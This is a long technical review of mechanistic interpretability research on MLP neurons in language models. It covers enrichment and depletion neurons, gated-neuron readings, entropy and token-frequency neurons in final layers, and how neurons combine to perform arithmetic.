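Few neurons simply copy or cancel what they read. A writing weight of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 has a component of 0.5 along the reading weight and 0.87 at right angles to it, so most of what it writes is new. Even at a cosine of 0.8, which few neurons exceed, the new component is 0.6. Gerstner and Schütze therefore describe enrichment as adding related information. For example, one neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B is active on "Egypt", has "Egypt" among the top tokens of all three weight vectors, and promotes the ending "ian". They examined this neuron only briefly, and the cosine alone can't show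 that the new component is related to what the neuron reads.

A neuron's input and output can be related even when their cosine is near zero. Neuron 29.4101 is classified as orthogonal output, but both of its reading weights match "YouTube", and it promotes words such as "views" and "channels" while suppressing "YouTube". In terms of meaning, it is at least as good an example of adding related information as the "Egypt" neuron.

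The order is different in older models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports the cosines for GPT-2, where neurons with opposed reading and writing weights are mostly in the earlier layers. In OPT, too, the token detectors that lower the scores of their own tokens are in the first half of the network. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure.

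Even if that is true, the gates may not be responsible. GPT-2 and OPT also differ from the newer models in their training data and in how they represent position, among other things. The evidence for OPT is also indirect, because Voita and colleagues identified the detectors by their activations. A neuron can be active only on "weather" and write against "weather" even if its input and output weights are not opposed. To isolate the effect of gating, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in gating and compare the cosines layer by layer.

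### Double checking

In most neurons, the gate and linear reading weights are nearly orthogonal, yet they sometimes seem to detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This is possible because two orthogonal vectors can both be close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1).

Suppose (1, 1) is the direction for a concept. The table compares the activations of two neurons. The first uses (1, 0) for both the gate and the linear reading, while the second uses (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the linear reading.

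| Input | Both readings (1, 0) | Gate (1, 0), linear (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, −2) | 3.52 | −3.52 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Only (2, 2) points in the direction of the concept. The neuron with a single check responds just as strongly to (2, −2), and to any other input whose first entry is large and positive. The neuron with two checks has a strongly positive activation only if both entries are positive, which narrows the region from half the plane to a quarter. The same fractions hold in a space with thousands of dimensions.

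A neuron could instead use the concept's own direction for both readings, but it would be less selective. With both weight vectors equal to (1, 1)/√2, the input (3, −1) gives an activation of about 1.6, even though its second entry is evidence against the concept. If each reading checks one entry separately, the same input gives −2.86.

This negative value is large enough that the neuron writes strongly against the concept when the gate is open and the linear reading is negative. Neuron 25.8607 in OLMo-7B may work this way. All three of its weight vectors match words for cities, while the reverse of its writing weight matches villages and national governments. The neuron is active on "Paris". If the gate detects a city but the linear reading is negative, the neuron promotes the alternatives, which would be useful in a sentence where "Paris" means the French government. Gerstner and Schütze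 infer this from the weights and did not test it on such sentences.

It is unclear how common double checking is. Gerstner and Schütze use it to explain why so many neurons have reading weights nearly at right angles to each other, but unrelated weights would also be nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions. A gate for "verb" and a linear reading for "review" give the same cosine as two checks for "review". Telling these cases apart requires finding out what each weight detects, which researchers have so far done only for individual neurons. Two of the clearest cases, the "well" and "these" neurons, have reading weights with cosines of 0.48 and 0.50, so each neuron's two checks overlap considerably. The "there" neuron is a better example because its reading weights have a cosine of −0.03, and "here" is a top token for both.

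### When the gate is slightly negative

Swish dips below zero for negative inputs, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 at an input of −1.28, so a slightly negative gate reading reverses what a neuron writes instead of switching it off. This is why the conditional enrichment neuron in the table of idealized neurons weakens "review" when V is −1.

In OLMo-7B, the depletion neuron for "again" behaves this way. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of its two readings, and applied it to about 20 million tokens of text. With signs chosen so that the writing weight promotes "again", both reading weights point away from "again", and the four cases are:

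| Gate reading | Linear reading | Effect on "again" | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Promotes | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Suppresses | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead" (67.7% of all tokens) |
| Negative | Positive | Suppresses slightly | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Promotes slightly | Where "again" is likely, as after "once" (17.3% of all tokens) |

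In the last case, which is the easiest to interpret, the neuron does the opposite of depletion. After "once", the residual stream already favours "again", both readings are negative, and the neuron adds a little more of "again".

A list of the neuron's strongest activations would not include this case, because activations here reach at most 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 when the gate is open. They are still not negligible, since Swish never goes below −0.28 and an activation of 1.58 therefore requires a linear reading of at least 5.6 in magnitude.

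We can predict from the cosines what a neuron would write for a given input, but not which inputs it usually gets. The two reading weights have a cosine of 0.72, so if residual vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the readings would have the same sign about 75 per cent of the time. In real text, they have opposite signs on more than two thirds of tokens.

Gerstner and Schütze report that, across the model, a neuron's linear cosine has a strong negative correlation with how often its gate reading is positive. Enrichment neurons therefore have positive gate readings less often than depletion neurons.

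An intervention across many neurons suggests that models rely on negative gate readings. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) chose the neurons in each layer whose gate readings deviated most from a normal distribution, and set their negative readings to zero while leaving the positive ones unchanged. Doing this to 2 per cent of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5 per cent. Changing random neurons had a much smaller effect. In Mistral, changing about half of all neurons, those closest to a normal distribution, did as much damage as changing the most deviant 1 per cent. Only changing the deviant neurons sharply reduced accuracy on grammar tests.

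They explain this by the fact that some negative readings are more negative than others. A gate reading of −6 gives a Swish value of −0.015 and a reading of −1.3 gives −0.28, so a neuron can distinguish two inputs even if both readings are negative. For one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the most strongly separated pairs of inputs were mostly grammatical words such as "for" and "the", and both readings were negative in eight of the top ten pairs.

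Some of the damage may come from the usual problem with zero ablation, since a neuron whose gate reading is usually negative loses its output on nearly every token. Either way, treating Swish as ReLU would change these models considerably. Kong and colleagues did not sort neurons by their cosines, so we don't know how often the effect involves a depletion neuron strengthening what it normally weakens.

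### Stages of inference

Gerstner and Schütze connect the shift from enrichment to depletion with a broader hypothesis about depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), deleted and swapped layers in language models and proposed four stages:

- **Detokenization** joins word pieces into words.
- **Feature engineering** builds up features of the text. Probes become more accurate, but the prediction of the next token barely improves.
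- **Prediction ensembling** combines many components to turn these features into plausible next tokens.
- **Residual sharpening** removes features that are no longer useful. In this stage, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found causal evidence for part of the first stage. They used activation patching to locate detokenization of English words in layer 1 of Llama2-7B. Attention brings a signal from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one, and the MLP layer combines that signal with the last piece's embedding.

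Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons carry out feature engineering in the middle of the model and that depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening at the end. The first idea also fits research on factual recall, in which early layers add related attributes to the representation of a subject. But the argument rests on the neurons being in the right layers and having plausible weights, and any type of neuron that peaks in the early-middle layers would fit feature engineering equally well. They planned ablation experiments to test both ideas but did not include any in their 2025 paper.

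Their own counts fit the second idea poorly. OLMo-7B has only 847 depletion neurons, of which 187 are labeled as promoting a small set of tokens and none as suppressing such a set, although sharpening should involve more suppression. But these labels are unreliable, because the researchers had to guess the usual sign of a gated neuron's activation from the cosine between its two reading weights. The guess is wrong for the "again" neuron, which is labeled as promoting "again" but suppresses it on more than two thirds of tokens.

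One direct test would be to ablate the conditional enrichment neurons in layers 7 to 11 and, in a separate run, the same number of orthogonal output neurons in those layers. If the hypothesis is right, probes for features in the layers just after the ablation should lose more accuracy in the first run than in the second.

*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Weakening Neurons* (2026) by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze. "Weakening" is probably a new name for depletion, and the subtitle attributes "outsize influence" to these neurons. Influence alone would not show what these neurons do, because ablating a neuron can harm predictions whether it sharpens them, carries a constant that later layers need or, like the "again" neuron after "once", reinforces a word that was already likely.

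## How do neurons in the last layers adjust the prediction?

Two models that differ only in their random starting weights can learn to make similar predictions with different neurons. A neuron that has a counterpart in every such model is therefore worth studying closely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a search for such neurons, which found several kinds in the last layers that adjust the prediction.

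### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran the same 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 Medium models with different starting weights. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and averaged the four correlations. Each model has 98,304 neurons, so the best match can have a high correlation by chance. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation was more than 0.5 higher with real neurons than with mixtures.

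Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, passed. The share was the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. However, the matched models had the same architecture and training data, which should make matches as likely as possible, so neurons that recur across different model families are presumably rarer.

Universal neurons tend to be inactive on most text and strongly active on a little of it, as we would expect of neurons that respond to a single feature. Many of those in the first two layers each detect a single word. Nearly all of those in the later layers raise or lower the scores of a recognizable group of tokens.

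### Prediction, suppression and partition

A neuron's vocabulary projection gives one number per token, and the distribution of these numbers shows what kind of effect the neuron has. Variance measures how much the numbers differ overall. Kurtosis is high if a few tokens stand out from the rest, and skew shows in which direction they stand out:

skew = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³

The table gives all three for idealized neurons in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

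| Type | Effect on the tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 50 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 |
| Suppression | −1 for 50 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.001 | −31.6 | 995 |
| Partition | +1 for half of the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | −2 |

One prediction neuron in GPT-2 Medium promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the others, which in effect separates new words from continuations of the current one.

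From about the middle of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more and more common, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. All five models show this pattern. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score predictions, which might have produced it, but Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found much the same in five Pythia models, which use separate vectors. (Suppression neurons are not the same as depletion neurons, which weaken a direction that they read, whether or not it corresponds to any tokens.)

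Oddly, a suppression neuron is active far more often when the next token is one that it suppresses. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues think that such a neuron responds when one of its tokens, such as a year, is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens average out one another's errors. Suppose earlier layers give years a probability of 90 per cent in contexts where a year follows only 70 per cent of the time. A neuron that lowers the probability to 70 per cent then improves the predictions on average, although it makes them worse in the 70 per cent of cases where a year does follow. Researchers could test this explanation by ablating the neurons and comparing the predicted share of years with the actual share.

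### Entropy neurons

Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with very large weights should be useful enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found most of the such neurons they examined uninteresting. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights in one GPT-2 Medium model had the lowest variance of all, meaning that it barely changed the tokens' scores relative to one another. Fixing its activation at a high value still greatly increased the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

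Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such a neuron can change the entropy:

1. The unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of about 12 of the 768 dimensions.
2. Entropy neurons write long vectors that lie almost entirely in these directions.
3. The residual vector becomes longer, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number.
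4. Every token's score shrinks by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between the scores narrow and the probabilities move closer together.

For example, suppose the final residual vector is (4, 2, 4, 0), and the model uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1. The RMS is √(36/4) = 3. An entropy neuron with an activation of 4 and a writing weight of (0, 0, 0, 2) adds 8 to the last entry, which raises the RMS to √(100/4) = 5. The three tokens' unembedding vectors are all 0 in that entry, so the neuron affects their scores only through the larger RMS, which shrinks each score to three fifths of its previous value.

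| Token | Unembedding vector | Score without the neuron | Probability | Score with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 84.4% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| B | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 11.4% | 1.2 | 20.5% |
| C | (0, 0, 0.75, 0) | 1 | 4.2% | 0.6 | 11.3% |

The entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.83. If we hold the divisor at 3 instead of letting it rise to 5, the neuron has no effect.

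Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on real neurons. They replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the normalization's divisor frozen at its original value. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

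Researchers have found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. About 80 per cent of these neurons' effect passed through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in the Pythia models and Gemma, so the neurons in those models must also change some scores directly. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, may help entropy neurons form. Of two otherwise identical Pythia 160M models, the one trained with dropout had an unembedding matrix that responded less to its weakest directions.

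In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, and retrained the models briefly after each change. The entropy neurons became inactive, which is unsurprising because they write in ignored directions and can affect the scores only by changing the divisor. The loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only about 0.03, so GPT-2 models can evidently do without this mechanism, although other neurons may have taken over its function during the retraining.

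### Hedging against confident mistakes

Whether a flatter distribution helps depends on which token comes next. In the three-token example, the neuron raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.38 if A is correct, and lowers it from 3.17 to 2.18 if C is correct. The neuron would therefore help a model that would otherwise give A too high a probability.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small appears to make the model's predictions less confident. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the mean, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the neuron was active after "Mes", where the model wrongly predicted "otherapy".

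Repeated text activates this neuron strongly. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 becomes very confident in its predictions on the second copy. Limiting the neuron's activation lowered the entropy of those predictions by up to another 70 per cent, compared with at most 20 per cent for repeated phrases in ordinary text. The signal comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Turning off the strongest induction head lowered the neuron's mean activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text lowered it only to 8, so the neuron mostly responds to the repetition itself rather than the particular token being copied.

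These neurons might also explain why further training, such as training to follow instructions, changes a language model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that they cannot, because mostly the same neurons meet the criteria for entropy neurons before and after this training, with similar weights. This conclusion is a little too strong, because neurons with unchanged weights can still become active on different text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also points out that the evidence on these neurons is about the calibration of the output, not how a model works out its confidence in an answer.

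### Token-frequency neurons

If a model knows nothing about the next token, its best guess is the overall frequency of each token in text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the prediction toward or away from these frequencies. They defined a direction in the space of scores in which token i has the entry

vᵢ = log(frequency of token i) − average log frequency

A neuron that adds a multiple of v to the scores raises the probabilities of common tokens relative to rare ones, or lowers them if the multiple is negative. For example, if one token is 100 times as common as another, adding 0.1 × v multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 100^0.1, or about 1.6.

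In a test similar to the one for entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron, then restored the scores' component along v and checked how much of the change in loss remained. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60 per cent of the effect on loss disappeared. They also measured the distance between the prediction and the overall frequencies using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In Pythia 1B, ablating these neurons changed that distance about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons changed it much more.

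Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the prediction closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency warrants. The neuron usually makes the model less confident, but limiting its activation on repeated passages raised the entropy of the prediction, so there it makes the model more confident.

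*Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a small group of last-layer neurons in Pythia models develops an unusually large effect on rare tokens during training, with some promoting these tokens and others suppressing them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that such neurons are scattered across the MLP layer.

### A routine path and an exception path in GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, proposes that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small adjusts the prediction through a routine path for most tokens and an exception path for difficult ones. Balogh found the best linear approximation to the layer and measured how far the layer's real output was from it on each token. On the quarter of tokens where the approximation was closest, seven "consensus" neurons were each active 75 to 99 per cent of the time. On the 5 per cent where it was worst, they were active only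 16 to 26 per cent of the time. Neuron 2123 showed the opposite pattern, and was active on 0.4 per cent of the tokens in the first group and 81 per cent of those in the second.

| Consensus neurons active | How often neuron 2123 is active | Average length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
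| All 7 | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

All 3,072 neurons process every token, so the two "paths" are two typical patterns of activity. These patterns overlap more than Balogh's description of the relation between neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons as "a hard IF/ELSE" suggests. By Balogh's counts, consensus neuron 2 is active on 78 per cent of all tokens and still on about 32 per cent of those that activate neuron 2123. The gradual trend in the table is better evidence. None of 1,000 randomly chosen groups with similar activation rates showed such a strong trend, and neither did an untrained GPT-2.

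In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh sorts 20 neurons of the exception path into three groups, which together with the consensus neurons makes 27 named neurons.

| Group | Neurons | Proposed function | Share of output length on exception tokens | Change in perplexity when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including neuron 2123 | Push toward words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
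| Specialists | 5 | Detect the boundaries of clauses and paragraphs | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | | | +2.1% |

Removing the entire layer raised perplexity by 16.9 per cent, so most of the layer's contribution must come from neurons outside these groups. Setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent, and forcing it to be active on routine tokens had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that the neuron indicates which path is in use but does not control which one is used.

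Four of the 20 neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in this layer. This casts doubt on some of the proposed functions, because a list of the tokens a neuron promotes leaves out its effect through the normalization. The core neurons write very long vectors but have little effect on perplexity. Balogh takes this to mean that they add a constant that the rest of the residual stream overrides. For neurons 2123 and 2910, at least, much of the vector may instead lie in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Ablating the core with the normalization frozen would help decide between these explanations.

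Hedging may also explain a result that Balogh interprets as waste. When all seven consensus neurons are active, the layer lowers the correct token's probability by 2 percentage points on average, so Balogh suggests skipping the layer for these tokens. However, removing it raised perplexity on these tokens by 10.1 per cent. Both results can be true because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the layer lowers one correct token from 90 to 80 per cent and raises another from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The average probability falls by about 4.5 points, but the average loss improves from 3.51 to 2.41.

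The evidence for the two paths comes from one author, one small model and Wikipedia text. Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Those numbers refer to unrelated neurons in the larger models, so the result is little evidence that the pattern is absent there. *Darkness Visible* predicts a similar structure in the last MLP layer of deeper models, which Balogh has not yet tested. The two papers also differ on how often neuron 2123 has an activation above 1. The first reports 6.2 per cent of tokens and the second 11.3 per cent, although both used about half a million tokens from the same collection of articles.

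### Evidence from gated models

Of these findings, the one about entropy neurons has the best support in gated models. Stolfo and colleagues got very different results from their two gated models, LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, but their ungated models also differed greatly from one another. Gating alone therefore doesn't seem to determine how much of the neurons' effect passes through the normalization.

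*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) also reports neurons that write mostly into ignored directions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons have shorter writing weights than others in the layer, whereas in GPT-2 they have longer ones. The mechanism could still be the same, because a gated neuron with a short writing weight can add a long vector if the product of its two readings is large. But researchers discovered entropy neurons by searching for unusually large weights, and that search would miss the ones in Llama 3 8B.

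Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether entropy neurons stop a model from copying false statements. One prompt gave a false sentence naming Google as the maker of Mac OS X Panther, then repeated the sentence without the company's name. Phi-1.5, an ungated model, answered "Apple", but switched to "Google" when the researchers ablated its entropy neurons by setting them to their average activations. Only 0.4 per cent of Phi-1.5's answers from memory switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2 per cent when random neurons were ablated. The effect was clearer for answers that matched neither memory nor the prompt, of which 2.5 per cent switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, ablating entropy neurons switched 6.2 per cent of such answers.

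In Llama 3 8B, ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating about 99 of 100 random groups of neurons did. In Mistral, the effect exceeded that of only 91 of 100 random groups, which is weak evidence. Hedging alone cannot explain these changes, because the models always gave their top-ranked token, and in Llama 3 8B, dividing all scores by the same number cannot change which token that is. The neurons must therefore also affect the scores directly.

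Prediction and suppression neurons are harder to tell apart in gated models. In GPT-2, the sign of the skew is enough because a strong activation is always positive. A gated neuron's strong activations can also be negative, so researchers need to know the activation's sign on real text as well.

So far, the other findings come from models without gated neurons. Stolfo and colleagues looked for token-frequency neurons only in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, and Balogh studied the two paths only in GPT-2.

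## How do neurons combine to do arithmetic?

Researchers have traced how neurons combine in more detail for arithmetic than for any other behaviour. Each question has one right answer, and researchers can run every pair of operands (the numbers to combine) through a model to see which pairs activate a given neuron. The first detailed accounts came from tiny transformers trained only to add.

### Numbers as angles

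Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, called the modulus, as the hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, and worked out its algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network places the numbers around a circle. The number n has the angle 360° × n/p, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, α and β:

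cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Attention brings the coordinates of both numbers to the same position, and the MLP layer supplies most of the nonlinearity needed to multiply these coordinates. Its ReLU neurons can only approximate the products.

For example, to compute 8 + 6 with a modulus of 12, 8 becomes an angle of 240° and 6 becomes 180°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is an angle of 60° and represents the number 2.

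The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. That cosine is a weighted combination of the sum's two coordinates, so it needs no further nonlinear step. The right answer scores 1, but with a modulus of 113, its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore also uses circles on which every step is k times as large. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, but a wrong answer close to it on one circle is usually far away on another. The trained network used five values of k.

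Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock, and in *The Clock and the Pizza* they describe a second one, the pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°. That is half of 240° + 180°, so the network only has to double the angle, and it can do so approximately without multiplying the two numbers' coordinates:

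1. Two ReLU neurons give an absolute value, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).
2. The absolute value of the first coordinate minus that of the second is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. This stands in for the cosine of the doubled angle.
3. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61, which stands in for the sine.
4. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, close to the 60° of the right answer.

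Unlike the clock, the pizza doesn't work on a circle where the two numbers are opposite each other. This happens with 8 + 2, where the midpoint is the centre of the circle and so has no direction. The network then has to rely on circles with other values of k. In general, the pizza's scores get weaker as the two numbers move apart on the circle, which lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues found both, depending on details such as the network's width and how much its attention could vary, and some networks used both at once. Knowing that a model arranges numbers in a circle is therefore not enough to tell how its neurons add them.

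### Comparing years in GPT-2

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any two-digit number above 11 makes sense. Attention heads carry the starting year to the last position, where neurons in the later MLP layers lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

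As a made-up example, three neurons with fixed thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 could together lower the scores of years that are too early. Each neuron is active if the last two digits of the starting year are at or above its threshold, and an active neuron subtracts 1 from the score of every year below its threshold. If the starting year is 1725, the first two neurons are active, so the years 00 to 09 lose 2 points, 10 to 19 lose 1, and the rest lose nothing. The years 20 to 25 are also too early but keep their scores. A sharp comparison needs more thresholds, or other neurons that cover the years close to the starting year.

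Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the analysis in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* using cross-layer transcoders, which had 16 times as many features per layer as GPT-2 has neurons. It used the 1711 prompt to select the most influential features, then changed the starting year to see which end years each feature promoted.

| Feature | Starting years with an effect | Effect on the end year |
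|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Promotes years above 12, and most strongly those above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Promotes years from about 10 to 30, suppresses later ones |
| 349410 | 11 | Promotes years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Promotes early years, suppresses later ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Promotes even years, suppresses odd ones |

Few of these features compare anything by themselves. Feature 425104 promotes late years whatever the starting year, including 62 after 1790. Feature 349410 is more like a table entry. Feature 402486 works against the comparison. The parity feature has no obvious use for the task, and is also active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

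Hanna and colleagues' neurons had tidier effects that followed the starting year more closely. Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference. It also measured only each feature's direct effect on the scores and did not ablate any, so we don't know how much GPT-2 depends on what the features represent. Still, in both versions the comparison comes from adding up many partial preferences.

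### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar pattern for all four basic operations. They studied Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have gated neurons, and Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which do not. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands up to 300 and an answer that fits in one token. In Llama3-8B, the calculation has three steps:

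1. The first MLP layer adds numerical features to each operand. One neuron is active on numbers above 100, for example, and another on numbers that end in 8.
2. Attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the "=" sign. Three heads, one for each token, matter for all four operations.
3. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers at the "=" sign produce the answer. A linear probe can extract it only from there.

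They then patched every neuron in these later layers separately. The circuit's faithfulness stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, and replaced the activations of the others with averages. Their measure is more lenient than accuracy because it uses the correct answer's score divided by the highest score. If the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong one 20, the ratio is still 0.95.

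Most of the important neurons follow a rule that a person can state, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. These examples are from Llama3-8B:

| Neuron | Operation | Active when | Numbers it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.12439 | Subtraction | The result is between 150 and 180 | 150 to 180 |
| 31.2919 | Addition | The result's tens digit is 6, especially if it ends in 64 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
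| 17.1463 | Addition | An operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979 |
| 29.1647 | Subtraction | The result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| 30.8806 | Subtraction | The operands are equal | 0 |

Several neurons can together pick out an answer that none of them picks out alone. For example, in 226 − 68 = 158, suppose one neuron adds 1 point to every number from 150 to 180, another to numbers that end in 8, and a third to numbers from 140 to 160. Then 158 gets 3 points, while 148, 168 and 178 get only 2.

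Some neurons have no such direct effect on the answer. Those that respond to a single operand often don't promote any sensible numbers, so they probably provide input for later layers.

Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons by comparing each one with a long list of possible rules. If k prompts fitted a rule, they took the k prompts that activated the neuron most strongly and accepted the rule if at least 60 per cent of them fitted it. This classified 91 per cent of the important neurons. The test is weak for broad rules. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so about 50 per cent of an unrelated neuron's top prompts would fit that rule by chance. A chance match is very unlikely for a narrow rule such as "the result ends in 64".

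The ablations are stronger evidence. Setting all the neurons of one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that a given prompt fitted and removed the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training they tested. They chose the neurons by their heuristics, not by their measured effect on the prompt, so this test is less circular than the suppression test for knowledge neurons.

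Llama3-8B answers 97 per cent of these addition prompts correctly and 84 per cent of the multiplication prompts. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's score. Some neurons are inactive on prompts that fit their rule, and others promote the correct number only weakly.

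### Symbols, words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic in general, the model should also use them when the same problem appears in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) by giving three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each problem as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right as symbols, 65 per cent in words and 97 per cent in code.

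The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each of the three forms. They used attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then ranked those with activation patching. The overlap between the three rankings peaked at about the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell, so the most important neurons tend to matter for all three forms, and less important ones are more specific. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the correct answer's score. Removing them lowered the score sharply, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

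They also took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For example, if the model solved 23 × 17 in code but not in symbols, they copied the activations from the last token of the code version, just before the model output 391. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures with symbols for addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent for multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

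Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations of one circuit rather than from separate circuits. Their results show that these neurons can determine the answer in every form, but provide less evidence about why the model failed. Many of the neurons directly promote particular results, so copying their activations from a run that produces 391 also copies much of the answer. The original error may have arisen in attention or in the first 16 layers, which the study did not examine.

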